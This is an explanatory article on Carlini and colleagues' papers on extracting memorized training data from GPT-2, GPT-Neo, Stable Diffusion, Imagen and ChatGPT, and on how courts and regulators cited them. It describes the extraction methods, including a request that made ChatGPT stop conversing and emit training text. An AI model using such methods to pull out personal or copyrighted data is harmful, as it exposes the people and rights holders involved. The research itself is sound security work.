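# Nicholas Carlini's memorization research in copyright and privacy disputes

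## What the extraction experiments did and found

Generative AI models produce text or images after training on very large collections of text or images, much of it from the web. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The training data does not ship with the finished model, and for some years many researchers assumed that a model trained on enough material would retain general patterns and almost nothing of any single page or picture. Between 2020 and 2023, Nicholas Carlini and various co-authors showed in four papers that large models sometimes output passages and pictures from their training data almost exactly. Litigants and regulators have since cited those papers in disputes over copyright and privacy.

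Carlini is a computer security researcher who worked at Google, first in Google Brain and then in Google DeepMind, when all four papers appeared. He left in March 2025 for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planning to stay a year, he explained in *Career Update* (2025). He was still there in April 2026, when Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) introduced him as being from Anthropic. In June, the software blogger Simon Willison noted reports that Carlini was in Washington with Anthropic colleagues to meet the Commerce Department. Both employers build generative models, as do the defendants in the copyright suits.

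Newer systems have replaced every model in these experiments, so none of the percentages below describes a product on sale in December 2026.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A model has memorized a piece of training data when its weights encode that piece closely enough for someone to reconstruct a near-exact copy from the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately causes the model to output memorized data. For example, a researcher might send a model thousands of odd prompts to see whether it outputs any training data. Regurgitation is any output of memorized data, whether or not the user wanted it, as when a programmer asks for a sorting function and gets forty lines of someone else's file. "Memorize" is a technical term here and does not imply recall in the human sense.

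Memorization can happen because of what training rewards. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

L(θ) = −log ∏ f_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

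where f_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to token x_i after all the earlier tokens. The loss on the training set would be lowest for a model that had the right continuation ready for every opening in it, which amounts to perfect memorization. Real training on large collections stops far short of that. Developers check by comparing the loss on training text with the loss on unseen text, and for GPT-2, the model in the 2020 paper, the two differed by only about 10%. Many people took such small gaps as proof that memorization was negligible. But the gap is an average, and a few passages can have extremely low loss without moving it much.

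Diffusion models, a type of image generator, learn a different task. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) describe them in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* as nothing more than image denoisers. Training mixes random noise ε into a clean picture x to get x′ = √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, where a sets how much of the picture survives. The network predicts the noise, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, guided by a written prompt. If one picture appeared hundreds of times in the training data with nearly the same caption, the network can reduce its error by pulling any noise under that caption towards that picture. Someone who later types the caption may get the picture back.

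### Six hundred passages from GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It released the model but not the text. GPT-2 suited the experiment because the researchers could not tailor their method to answers they already had, and any training text they recovered was already public.

The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third began from an empty prompt. Another third did too, but under settings that made the first 20 tokens unusually random, to get more variety. The rest continued openings of five to ten tokens taken from other web pages.

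Most of this output was new text, so the authors had to find the copied passages. An obvious signal is perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to each token of a text. Perplexity alone worked badly because GPT-2 also gives high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to a single phrase repeated over and over. The authors therefore looked for text that was probable under GPT-2 but less predictable by another measure: either of two smaller versions of GPT-2, the ordinary compression program zlib, or GPT-2 on the same text in lower case. These four comparisons, plain perplexity, and the lowest perplexity in any 50-token window gave six rankings for each of the three sets of samples, or 18 lists. The authors picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each list.

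For each of these 1,800 candidates, one of four authors then searched the web and counted the candidate as memorized if a non-trivial stretch of it matched a page exactly. OpenAI checked the candidates against the original training text. In total, 604 distinct passages were memorized, about a third of the candidates. The list with the most copies, which paired web openings with the zlib ranking, had 67 out of 100.

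News items, log files and licence texts made up a good part of the extracted text. Another 32 samples contained contact details for people or businesses, and 31 contained source code. Starting from one code snippet, the researchers kept generating until they had an entire file of 1,450 lines. They could almost never recover the authorship notice or terms of use for the code they extracted, often because the notice appeared earlier in the file or in a separate one. This is relevant to claims about copyright management information (CMI), the author names, licence terms and similar notices whose removal US law restricts.

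The number 604 is a lower bound because it counts only the examples that Carlini and colleagues found and confirmed. They called the bound extremely loose, since they had read 1,800 samples out of 600,000. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), an essay for lawyers who cite the papers, Carlini recalls that the group stopped looking because, once they had shown a privacy leak, more examples added little to the argument.

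Side experiments in the same paper suggested that repetition and model size affect memorization. One training document contained a list of web addresses, some repeated many times. The full-size GPT-2 reproduced every tested address that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version reproduced none of them without extra help. The wording of the prompt also greatly affected how much GPT-2 reproduced. It gave the first 25 digits of π when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

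### Size, repetition and prompt length

Checking by hand cannot produce a memorization rate for a whole training set. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues therefore used models whose training text was public, so that a program could compare each completion with the original. The paper lists its six authors alphabetically and has no lead author.

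"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" uses a stricter definition than the earlier GPT-2 study. A string s is "extractable with k tokens of context" if the model outputs s when prompted with the k tokens that come directly before it in the training data. The model must pick the most probable token at every step, so the result doesn't depend on chance. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. In the experiments, s was always 50 tokens long, or around 25 words, and one wrong token counted as failure.

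Carlini and his co-authors mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, which came in four sizes from 125 million to 6 billion weights and were all trained on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection. They drew roughly 500,000 sequences from it, spread evenly across levels of repetition because a purely random sample would have contained hardly any heavily repeated text. This makes the trends visible, but the percentages from this sample do not represent The Pile as a whole.

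Larger models memorized more. For every tenfold increase in size, the share of sequences that a GPT-Neo model completed exactly rose by a nearly constant 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times in the training data, but often reproduced strings that occurred hundreds of times. They also completed more sequences when given longer prompts. The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of the sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450, so a test with short prompts misses text that a longer prompt would extract.

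Larger models might complete more sequences because they are better at guessing. Any competent model can continue a list of consecutive numbers that was not in its training data. To test this, Carlini and his co-authors gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which are similar in size to the GPT-Neo models but were trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, while the GPT-Neo model of comparable size completed 40%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, stock phrases and repeated tokens, and its completion rate did not rise with size in the same way. This comparison is the best evidence in the four papers that the effect comes from particular training data and not from general skill.

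The researchers ran a second test on a random sample to get an absolute figure. Given nearly all of a 1,000-token sequence, the largest model, with 6 billion weights, reproduced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-2. From such results they estimated that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2.

That 1% figure does not apply to other systems. A 3-billion-weight model from T5, a Google family trained to fill in gaps in a text, reproduced 3.5% of the sequences that occurred 100 times, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. In a separate comparison, removing duplicates from the training text cut memorization by a factor of three for sequences with fewer than 35 repeats, but not for the most repeated ones, probably because the filter had missed near-duplicates. A 66-billion-weight model from the OPT family,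 whose training data overlapped with The Pile, memorized a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and his co-authors could not tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or a slightly different mix of text.

### Near-copies from image generators

An exact-match test doesn't work for photographs, because a generated picture will hardly ever match the original in every pixel. The diffusion paper, whose joint lead authors are Carlini, Jamie Hayes and Milad Nasr, uses a measure of distance instead. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the average squared difference between their pixel values. It runs from 0 to 1, and a generated picture counted as extracted if it was within 0.15 of a training image.

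The researchers mainly targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model trained on 160 million captioned images. Testing every image would have taken too much computation, so they picked the 350,000 with the most near-duplicates in the training set and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in all. Different random starting noise normally produces different pictures, even from the same caption, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers flagged the group as a probable memorized image. They did the flagging without comparing the pictures to the training images, which they used afterwards to check the flagged results.

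Ninety-four pictures passed the distance test. The researchers also inspected the 1,000 most suspicious candidates by eye and found 13 more near-copies that had missed the threshold, for a total of 107. In the preprint of January 2023, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) had reported the same two counts but printed the total as 109. The wrong total appeared in court filings, and Carlini still used it in 2025.

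The paper's best-known example is a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. The training set included her Wikipedia picture with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". When prompted with only her name, Stable Diffusion produced a slightly degraded copy of the photograph. Its distance from the original was 0.031, too close to be a coincidence. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on the same measure.

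The test does not count images that reproduce only a likeness or a style. For example, a request for a photograph of Barack Obama produced an image that was clearly him, but it did not count because the nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away.

Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, 17% were products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse, and 61% had no notice but may have been protected through the websites that hosted them. Most had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, partly because the researchers had searched among heavily duplicated images. When they tried the 10,000 most unusual images, they recovered none from Stable Diffusion.

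Imagen, a larger Google model that was not open to the public, reproduced training images at a higher rate. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images and 3 of 500 unusual ones that occurred only once, so an image doesn't have to be duplicated in the training data to be reproduced. Carlini and his co-authors attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller training set.

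Most of the "over a thousand" extracted examples claimed in the abstract come from another experiment. Carlini and his co-authors trained 16 small models on halves of CIFAR-10, a standard research set of tiny pictures, generated about a million images and matched them against the originals. They found 1,280 copies, or 2.5% of the set. They compared every output with the full training set, which an outsider attacking a commercial system usually could not do. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) calls the work the canonical extraction attack on diffusion models and also notes that it depends on captions, known training images or several specially trained models. Carlini and his co-authors accepted these requirements because they wanted to measure leakage more than to build a practical attack. In a footnote, they left open whether such results mean that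 a network "contains" its training data.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, used far less computation than earlier work to recover training images from systems including the newer Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Many were what Webster called template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training image but change part of it. These appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicate training images.

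### Ten thousand passages from ChatGPT

The language models tested up to this point were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Most people use models that have had that training, which might have removed memorized text or kept the models from outputting it. Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), using gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold to developers. Nasr and Carlini were equal lead authors, and Katherine Lee was the senior author.

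Model output again counted as a copy if it matched 50 consecutive tokens, this time anywhere in the training text. To see whether shorter matches might be coincidence, the researchers compared the training collections with news articles written later, and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations. They doubled that length to set a safe threshold. Where a developer kept its training data secret, they searched nine terabytes of public web text instead. Copied passages missing from that text went uncounted, so these figures too are lower bounds.

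The researchers first tried ordinary prompts. They gave open models short snippets of Wikipedia to continue, and asked ChatGPT to repeat a snippet and then continue it. The table shows the share of output tokens that were part of a copied 50-token passage.

| Model | Share of output copied |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE, 7 billion weights | 1.438% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 0.852% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 0.789% |
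| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 0.515% |
| GPT-Neo, 6 billion weights | 0.220% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 0.031% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 0.02% |

The researchers then found a kind of request that made ChatGPT, which had appeared safest on these numbers, stop conversing and output text as a base model does. A small fraction of that text was training data. ChatGPT produced training data at 150 times its ordinary rate and three times the rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closely related non-conversational model used as a stand-in for the base model. With $200 of queries, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. The method was specific to this version of ChatGPT and worked on no other commercial model they tried. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

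The longest recovered passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. The researchers also recovered paragraphs from novels, whole poems such as "The Raven", fragments of code and the abstract of a *Nature* article. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the 15,000 outputs they checked for it. Carlini later described almost all of the recovered text as boring boilerplate that was on the web in many places, a description that matters more for copyright than for privacy.

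A standard statistical projection put the total at no fewer than 1.5 million distinct memorized 50-token sequences, but the researchers distrusted it because they had so little data to project from. By analogy with GPT-Neo, they guessed that the total was hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. A manual check suggested that the automatic count was also too low. Web searches showed that 150 of 494 outputs were copies, while comparison with the nine-terabyte collection had identified only 70.

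They had much better data for GPT-Neo itself, because they had generated far more text with it. They recovered over 30 million distinct sequences from the 6-billion-weight model and reasoned that this text, nearly a gigabyte of it, must be stored in the weights. Since the model compresses to a few gigabytes, they estimated that verbatim training text took up roughly a tenth of its capacity. They got this rough figure by dividing one size by the other, and nobody had located the text inside the model.

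The last experiment compared ChatGPT with a closely related instruct model. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, cut off the final 50 tokens of each, and asked both models to continue from what remained, which is essentially the 2022 test. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages, although it had already output all of them word for word, and the instruct model completed 75%. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the text had been memorized during the original training, that later training had mostly left it in place, and that a developer running the usual checks on the chat model would not have found it.

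## How US lawsuits used the papers

Artists, a photo agency and a group of programmers have cited Carlini's papers in US courts because experiments in which a model outputs its training data can help prove that an AI company copied their work. Some of the companies they sued have cited the same papers in reply.

Some claims in these suits concern the copying a developer does before training. A developer must obtain pictures to train an image generator, so plaintiffs can make these claims without evidence of memorization. The extraction experiments matter much more for claims that depend on the compressed copies theory, under which a finished model is itself a copy because it holds the training works in altered form.

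Judges in two of the cases used "Carlini Study" to mean different papers. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* it refers to the 2023 diffusion paper, and in *Doe v. GitHub* it refers to the 2022 paper on how memorization grows with model size, called the scaling paper below.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in a federal court in California on 13 January 2023. Stability AI distributes Stable Diffusion, Midjourney sells its own image generator, and DeviantArt is an art-sharing site whose DreamUp tool runs on Stable Diffusion.

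In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed nearly all of the artists' claims, but not the claim that Stability AI had copied pictures to train its model. The artists had also alleged that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of billions of images. Orrick told them to define the term, to give facts that made it plausible and, if they meant that the program contained mathematical methods for reconstructing the images, to explain that. He quoted these instructions in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). The point was especially important for DeviantArt, which had not trained a model and could hardly be liable for copying unless the model it used contained copies.

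Andersen and nine other artists responded in November with their *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which added a fourth defendant, Runway AI, for its part in training Stable Diffusion. Much of their support for the theory came from Stability AI, whose chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, had said that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. This cannot be literally true, because Mostaque put the number of images at 2 billion, which leaves about one byte for each. But a model does not have to divide its capacity evenly. It could hold a few pictures in detail and almost nothing of most others, which fits the extraction results.

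The artists then cited academic work, above all the diffusion paper. They described the experiment correctly, but added their own wording about storage around their quotations. The phrase "pervasive in large diffusion models" comes from the paper. The artists supplied its subject, "storage of copies of training images", and added "of these stored copies" in brackets later in the sentence. Carlini and his co-authors had deliberately left open whether a network "contains" its training data.

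Near the end of the paper, the researchers asked whether large models generate novel output or just copy and interpolate between training examples, and wrote that the question "remains open". The artists quoted this accurately, but ten paragraphs later they cited the same passage in support of "a stronger inference" that the models merely copy and interpolate.

They also made two predictions "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. The first was that a looser definition of copying would have turned up many more examples. Webster's follow-up study, which they cited, gives this some support. The second was that Stable Diffusion XL, which has 3.5 billion weights, would memorize more than version 1.4, which has under a billion. This is plausible but less certain, because memorization also depends on the length of training, the size of the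 training set and how many duplicates it contains.

The artists went furthest beyond the research in paragraph 393, part of their case against DeviantArt, where they alleged that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce protected expression from *each* of their registered works in the training set. They cited Carlini's finding that the model could "emit stored copies" of training images, and their lawyers' tests of the closely related version 1.5, which had produced images resembling the artists' work when prompted. The diffusion paper does not support the claim about each work, because Carlini and his co-authors had recovered about a hundred images, most of them heavily duplicated in the training data.

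DeviantArt attacked this weakness by pointing out that the researchers had chosen 350,000 of the most duplicated images and found only 109 near-copies, a figure DeviantArt took from the preprint, which gave the wrong total. DeviantArt argued that if the model reproduced so few of the images it was most likely to copy, it was not plausible that it could reproduce the artists' works. This is a fair reply to paragraph 393, but it treats a lower bound as the total. A generated image that failed the researchers' test for near-exact copies might still resemble its original closely enough to infringe copyright.

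Runway asked Orrick to consider the full text of three academic articles the artists had cited. Stability AI's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2024) challenged a new claim of inducement, the allegation that the company had distributed Stable Diffusion so that other people would infringe. It did not challenge the direct copying claim.

### What Judge Orrick decided

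In August 2024 Orrick let the copyright claims proceed against all four companies. He declined to use the papers to settle disputed facts, writing that the artists contested what the sample size and results implied and that he would not let the defendants' account of the research "foreclose" the claims. Besides the diffusion paper, the artists relied on Mostaque's remarks and on images they had generated themselves.

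The ruling is weak evidence about whether Stable Diffusion stores copies. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. Plausible means more than merely possible, which is a much lower standard than the one for winning at trial. Orrick had heard no expert witnesses and weighed no evidence, so he had not tested whether the artists read the diffusion paper correctly.

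Orrick did decide one legal point that helps the compressed copies theory. He held that the claim was not barred at this stage even if the artists' works exist in Stable Diffusion only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". He compared this to a film, which is the same film on videotape or on disc. The comparison helps the theory only if the model contains the works. Anyone with a player can watch the whole film on a disc, but the researchers could recover only a tiny fraction of the images they tried. Orrick recognized that the theory depended on whether the model contained the works "in some manner", and left that question for summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence and decides whether a claim needs a trial.

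In his 2025 essay, Carlini approved of the ruling. He thought Orrick had understood the study's limits and how it might or might not apply to the case.

PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that Orrick extended the case's schedule on 28 September 2026 at the artists' request, over Stability AI's opposition. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. At a hearing on 29 September 2027, Orrick is scheduled to consider summary judgment and whether the artists may sue on behalf of a larger class. He has set no trial date and wrote that he did not expect to grant further delays. As of early December 2026, the copyright claims remain pending against all four defendants, along with trademark-type claims against Midjourney, and no court has ruled on the evidence about storage.

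### "Explicitly trained to reconstruct"

In paragraph 131 of their complaint, the artists quoted the diffusion paper's statement that "diffusion models are explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". In his essay, Carlini objects to a filing that used the same quotation. He may have had a different filing in mind, because the words introducing the quotation in his essay differ from those in the artists' complaint, but his objection applies to both.

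Carlini first objects that lawyers should not attribute the sentence to him personally, since the paper has nine authors, although he did write something like it. His main objection is that the sentence compares two training methods. An older type of image generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN), combines a generator network that produces pictures with a discriminator network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator improves by producing pictures that the discriminator classifies as real, and it never receives a training picture as input. A diffusion model trains on noisy versions of the training pictures themselves. The researchers' point was that this difference might explain why diffusion models memorize more than GANs do.

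Carlini says the sentence does not describe what diffusion models are for, because nobody wants an image generator that only returns pictures people already have. He borrows a distinction from some of his co-authors between an objective, the mathematical function that training optimizes, and a goal, what the developers hope to achieve. A diffusion model's objective is to reconstruct the training images, but its developers' goal is to produce new ones.

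The artists' complaint blurs the distinction between a model's training objective and its developers' purpose. In paragraph 116, the artists alleged that the "primary objective" of a diffusion model is to reconstruct its training images as accurately as possible, and that this ability is not an "incidental side effect". The first part is close to correct in the technical sense of "objective", but in ordinary English it accuses the developers of intending to build a system that copies images.

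Carlini's explanation helps the companies much more on inducement than on the compressed copies theory. Inducement depends partly on what a company intended, and Orrick noted that the parties disagreed over whether reproduced images were a "glitch" or the result of "design". Under the compressed copies theory, intent matters less because a model could contain copies that its developers never wanted.

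### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs to train its models. In its US complaint, which Carlini discusses, Getty wrote that independent researchers had observed Stable Diffusion sometimes memorizing and regenerating specific training images.

Carlini calls this technically accurate but doubts that it helps Getty much. Getty was arguing that the model copied *its* images, but Carlini and his co-authors had found no copied Getty images in their experiment.

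That absence is only weak evidence in Stability AI's favour. The researchers tried captions from only 350,000 training images, so they could have tested at most about 3% of Getty's 12 million photographs. They chose images by how often they were duplicated, regardless of who owned them. An expert working for Getty could run a similar test with the agency's own pictures and captions, which would be far more relevant than the published one.

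Getty may not need such a test for its main accusation, because copying photographs to train a model is a separate act from storing them in the model. Stability AI asked the court to dismiss most of the suit. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson refused, allowing the claims of copyright infringement, trademark infringement, trademark dilution and unfair competition to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Her ruling, like the one in *Andersen*, was based on allegations, not evidence. Carlini had published his comments 13 months earlier and may have been discussing an earlier version of the complaint.

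### Doe v. GitHub in the district court

A group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. GitHub developed Copilot with OpenAI, and it was trained on public software projects hosted on GitHub. Many of those projects have open-source licences that let anyone reuse the code as long as they keep the author's name and the licence terms. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduces code without these notices.

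The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which makes it unlawful to intentionally remove or alter copyright management information (CMI). In January 2024 Judge Jon Tigar held that this provision requires an identical copy. This weakened the programmers' claim, because they had alleged that Copilot's output was often a modified version of their code. In *Andersen*, Orrick later followed Tigar's reasoning and dismissed the artists' CMI claims because they had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works. The near-copies in the diffusion paper could therefore support the artists' copyright claims but not their CMI claims.

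In their amended complaint, the programmers cited the scaling paper, quoted its heading "Bigger Models Memorize More" and argued that Copilot was increasingly likely to output their code verbatim. GitHub replied that the study could not negate the programmers' own admission that Copilot's suggestions were "more often" modified. It added that the programmers had tried and failed to make Copilot produce an identical copy of their code.

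Tigar sided with GitHub in June 2024. In the passage that Carlini reproduces, Tigar noted that the study was "not exclusively focused" on Copilot or Codex, the OpenAI model behind it, and did not concern the programmers' own works. He wrote that, at most, the study showed that a user might theoretically prompt Copilot to produce code that matched someone else's.

Tigar also wrote that the study had "concluded" that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". The study did not find this. Carlini and his co-authors had tested GPT-Neo and other language models, and Carlini states in his essay that they did not measure Copilot. Their paper qualified the claim with "reportedly" and credited it to a 2021 analysis by Albert Ziegler, who worked at GitHub. Tigar therefore mistook a finding by the defendant's own researcher for an independent academic result.

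Correcting the mistake would probably not have saved the claim, because the programmers would still have had only a study of other models and other people's code. But it would have left the court with no independent measurement of how often Copilot copies, whereas Tigar thought he had a reassuring one.

Carlini mostly agrees with Tigar's interpretation of the study and does not mention the misattribution. He also has doubts about how the programmers used the study. Larger models do memorize more when developers train them the same way, but developers may learn to make smaller models that work equally well, and those might memorize less. He and his co-authors also tested base models, which may behave differently from a finished product like Copilot.

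### Doe v. GitHub on appeal

The programmers appealed before the rest of the case was over. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide whether section 1202(b) requires identical copies, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. On 16 September 2026, a three-judge panel upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), with Judge Eric Miller writing the opinion.

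The panel first had to decide whether the programmers had standing, meaning an injury real enough to bring the claim in federal court. In their *Reply of Doe* (2025), the programmers argued that they had shown concrete evidence of a substantial risk of future harm. The panel agreed that the programmers had plausibly alleged such a risk. The complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim", and Miller mentioned their allegation that the chance of identical copies "is only increasing as the model scales".

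The programmers used the scaling paper to support that last point, so memorization research may have helped them indirectly. But Miller's summary of the allegations does not name the paper, and a trend among GPT-Neo models is less direct evidence of a risk to the programmers than examples involving their own code.

The judges then rejected the claim about Copilot's output. Section 1202(b) applies to someone who removes or alters copyright management information (CMI), which the judges read to mean taking it off a copy of an existing work. They held that, on the programmers' own account, Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices. If a similar or derivative work lacks CMI, the plaintiff must also allege facts showing that someone removed or altered it. The ruling on this claim had little to do with how often Copilot copies.

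This distinction matters for results like those of the 2020 GPT-2 experiment, in which the researchers recovered code but hardly ever its authorship notice. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, such results show that a notice is missing, but a plaintiff would still have to show that someone removed it. Close similarity may help prove removal. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting the companies, notes in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the court still allows such similarity as circumstantial evidence.

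The programmers also argued that the companies had removed CMI from their code during training. The panel refused to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it by not giving the court sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains. The judges therefore did not decide whether removing CMI from training data violates section 1202(b), and other plaintiffs may try the argument. Those plaintiffs would need evidence of how a developer processed its data, which extraction experiments do not provide.

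The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. Writing for the group in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) says the programmers were trying to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. The programmers had denied that they were asking for a general right to attribution, and the Authors Guild and several publishers' associations supported their appeal. The ruling did not address the programmers' two remaining claims, both for breach of contract.

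## How regulators and European courts treated memorization

While Judges Orrick and Tigar had to rule on particular complaints, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) considers more generally whether a trained model can itself be a copy. The Office, which advises Congress on copyright, had asked the public in August 2023 how developers use copyrighted works, and it received more than 10,000 comments.

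Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data in any format. OpenAI called the opposite view "a common and unfortunate misperception of the technology" and described weights as large strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships among tokens. Rights holders pointed to the models' output. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, argued that verbatim output has the same effect as retention, whatever the technical process. Universal Music Group cited its lawsuit against Anthropic, in which it and other publishers listed 500 examples of the company's model returning nearly identical lyrics in response to simple requests.

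The Office adopted an explanation from legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann under which both sides could be right about the same model. They argue that the patterns a model learns range from very abstract to very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorized text.

### The one percent figure

OpenAI accepted that some memorization happens but called it rare and "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited the 2022 scaling paper for a memorization rate of about 1% in one language model. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that, given the scale of training datasets, "even one percent may not be trivial". It cited the same paper and added that the model's training set, The Pile, includes over 200 million documents.

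The paper's 1% is a share of sequences, not documents. It comes from the random sample, in which Carlini and colleagues tested models on the last 50 tokens of 100,000 sequences. A long document contains many such sequences, and the same licence text can appear in thousands of documents, so 1% of sequences might come from far more or far fewer than 1% of documents. Multiplying the two figures to conclude that the model had memorized two million documents would therefore be a mistake.

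One percent of The Pile is about eight gigabytes of text, although much of that may be repeated passages. The Office did not calculate this figure, and its cautious wording is justified without it.

Meta's use of the figure is harder to defend. Carlini and his co-authors gave 1% as a conservative lower bound. With the longest prompts, the gap between their largest model and GPT-2 was five percentage points. The figure also describes a single model. Some other model families memorized much less, but the researchers thought the largest models of the time, with over 200 times as many weights, probably memorized many sequences that occur only a few times in their training data. Meta could fairly have cited the paper to show that this model did not reproduce most of its training text under this test, but the paper does not give a typical rate for language models.

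A memorization rate also doesn't show which text was memorized. The passages that all sizes of GPT-Neo reproduced were mostly unusual text, such as code snippets, or heavily duplicated text, such as open-source licences. A model could memorize 1% of its training data without containing a recognisable part of any plaintiff's novel, while another that memorized far less could contain a famous song in full.

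### When weights may be a copy

The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned that if a model can generate a verbatim or substantially similar copy of a training example, and the user did not supply that expression in the prompt, the expression must exist in some form in the model's weights. This legal conclusion does not depend on any rate of memorization. The Office's example was the Ann Graham Lotz portrait from the diffusion paper, since a three-word prompt could not have supplied the content of the photograph.

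US law treats a work as fixed in a copy if people can perceive or reproduce it from that copy, with a machine if necessary, for more than a transitory period. A model's weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further, and software can display what they encode. The US Copyright Office compared them to a JPEG file, which stores a picture as numbers describing a series of waves.

The Copyright Office concluded that there is "a strong argument" that copying a model's weights implicates the reproduction right for the memorized examples. This could affect a company that only downloads a finished model, as the artists allege DeviantArt did. But the Office limited its conclusion to models that have retained "substantial protectable expression" from the work at issue, so it agreed with Orrick's distinction between *Andersen* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which another judge had called a similar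 theory "nonsensical" in 2023. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had not alleged that Meta's model could output their books.

Under this test, the Lotz portrait is much stronger evidence than a successful extraction in the scaling paper. Each of those extractions is only about 25 words, sometimes produced after a prompt containing 950 tokens of the original. Many such fragments may be too short or too ordinary to count as substantial protected expression.

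The Office also cited the diffusion and ChatGPT papers on the factors that increase memorization. In a footnote, it quoted the diffusion paper's suggestion that diffusion models might outperform earlier image generators because they memorize more. Carlini and his co-authors had only raised this as a question, but if it were true, memorization would be harder to dismiss as a bug.

Even if a model's weights contain a copy, its developer can still argue fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The report does not bind judges, but they may adopt any of its reasoning they find persuasive. The Office released it in May 2025 as a pre-publication version, after inquiries from Congress. It promised a final version and expected no substantive changes to the conclusions.

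### Hamburg's view that models hold no personal data

Carlini and his co-authors wrote about memorization as a privacy problem. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If a model contains personal data, even storing the model counts as processing that data, so a company needs a legal basis to do it. The people concerned could ask to see their data, or to have it corrected or erased.

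Hamburg's data protection authority rejected that premise in July 2024. The HmbBfDI's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that language models store no personal data. In its view, people can assert their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself, and another company may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it.

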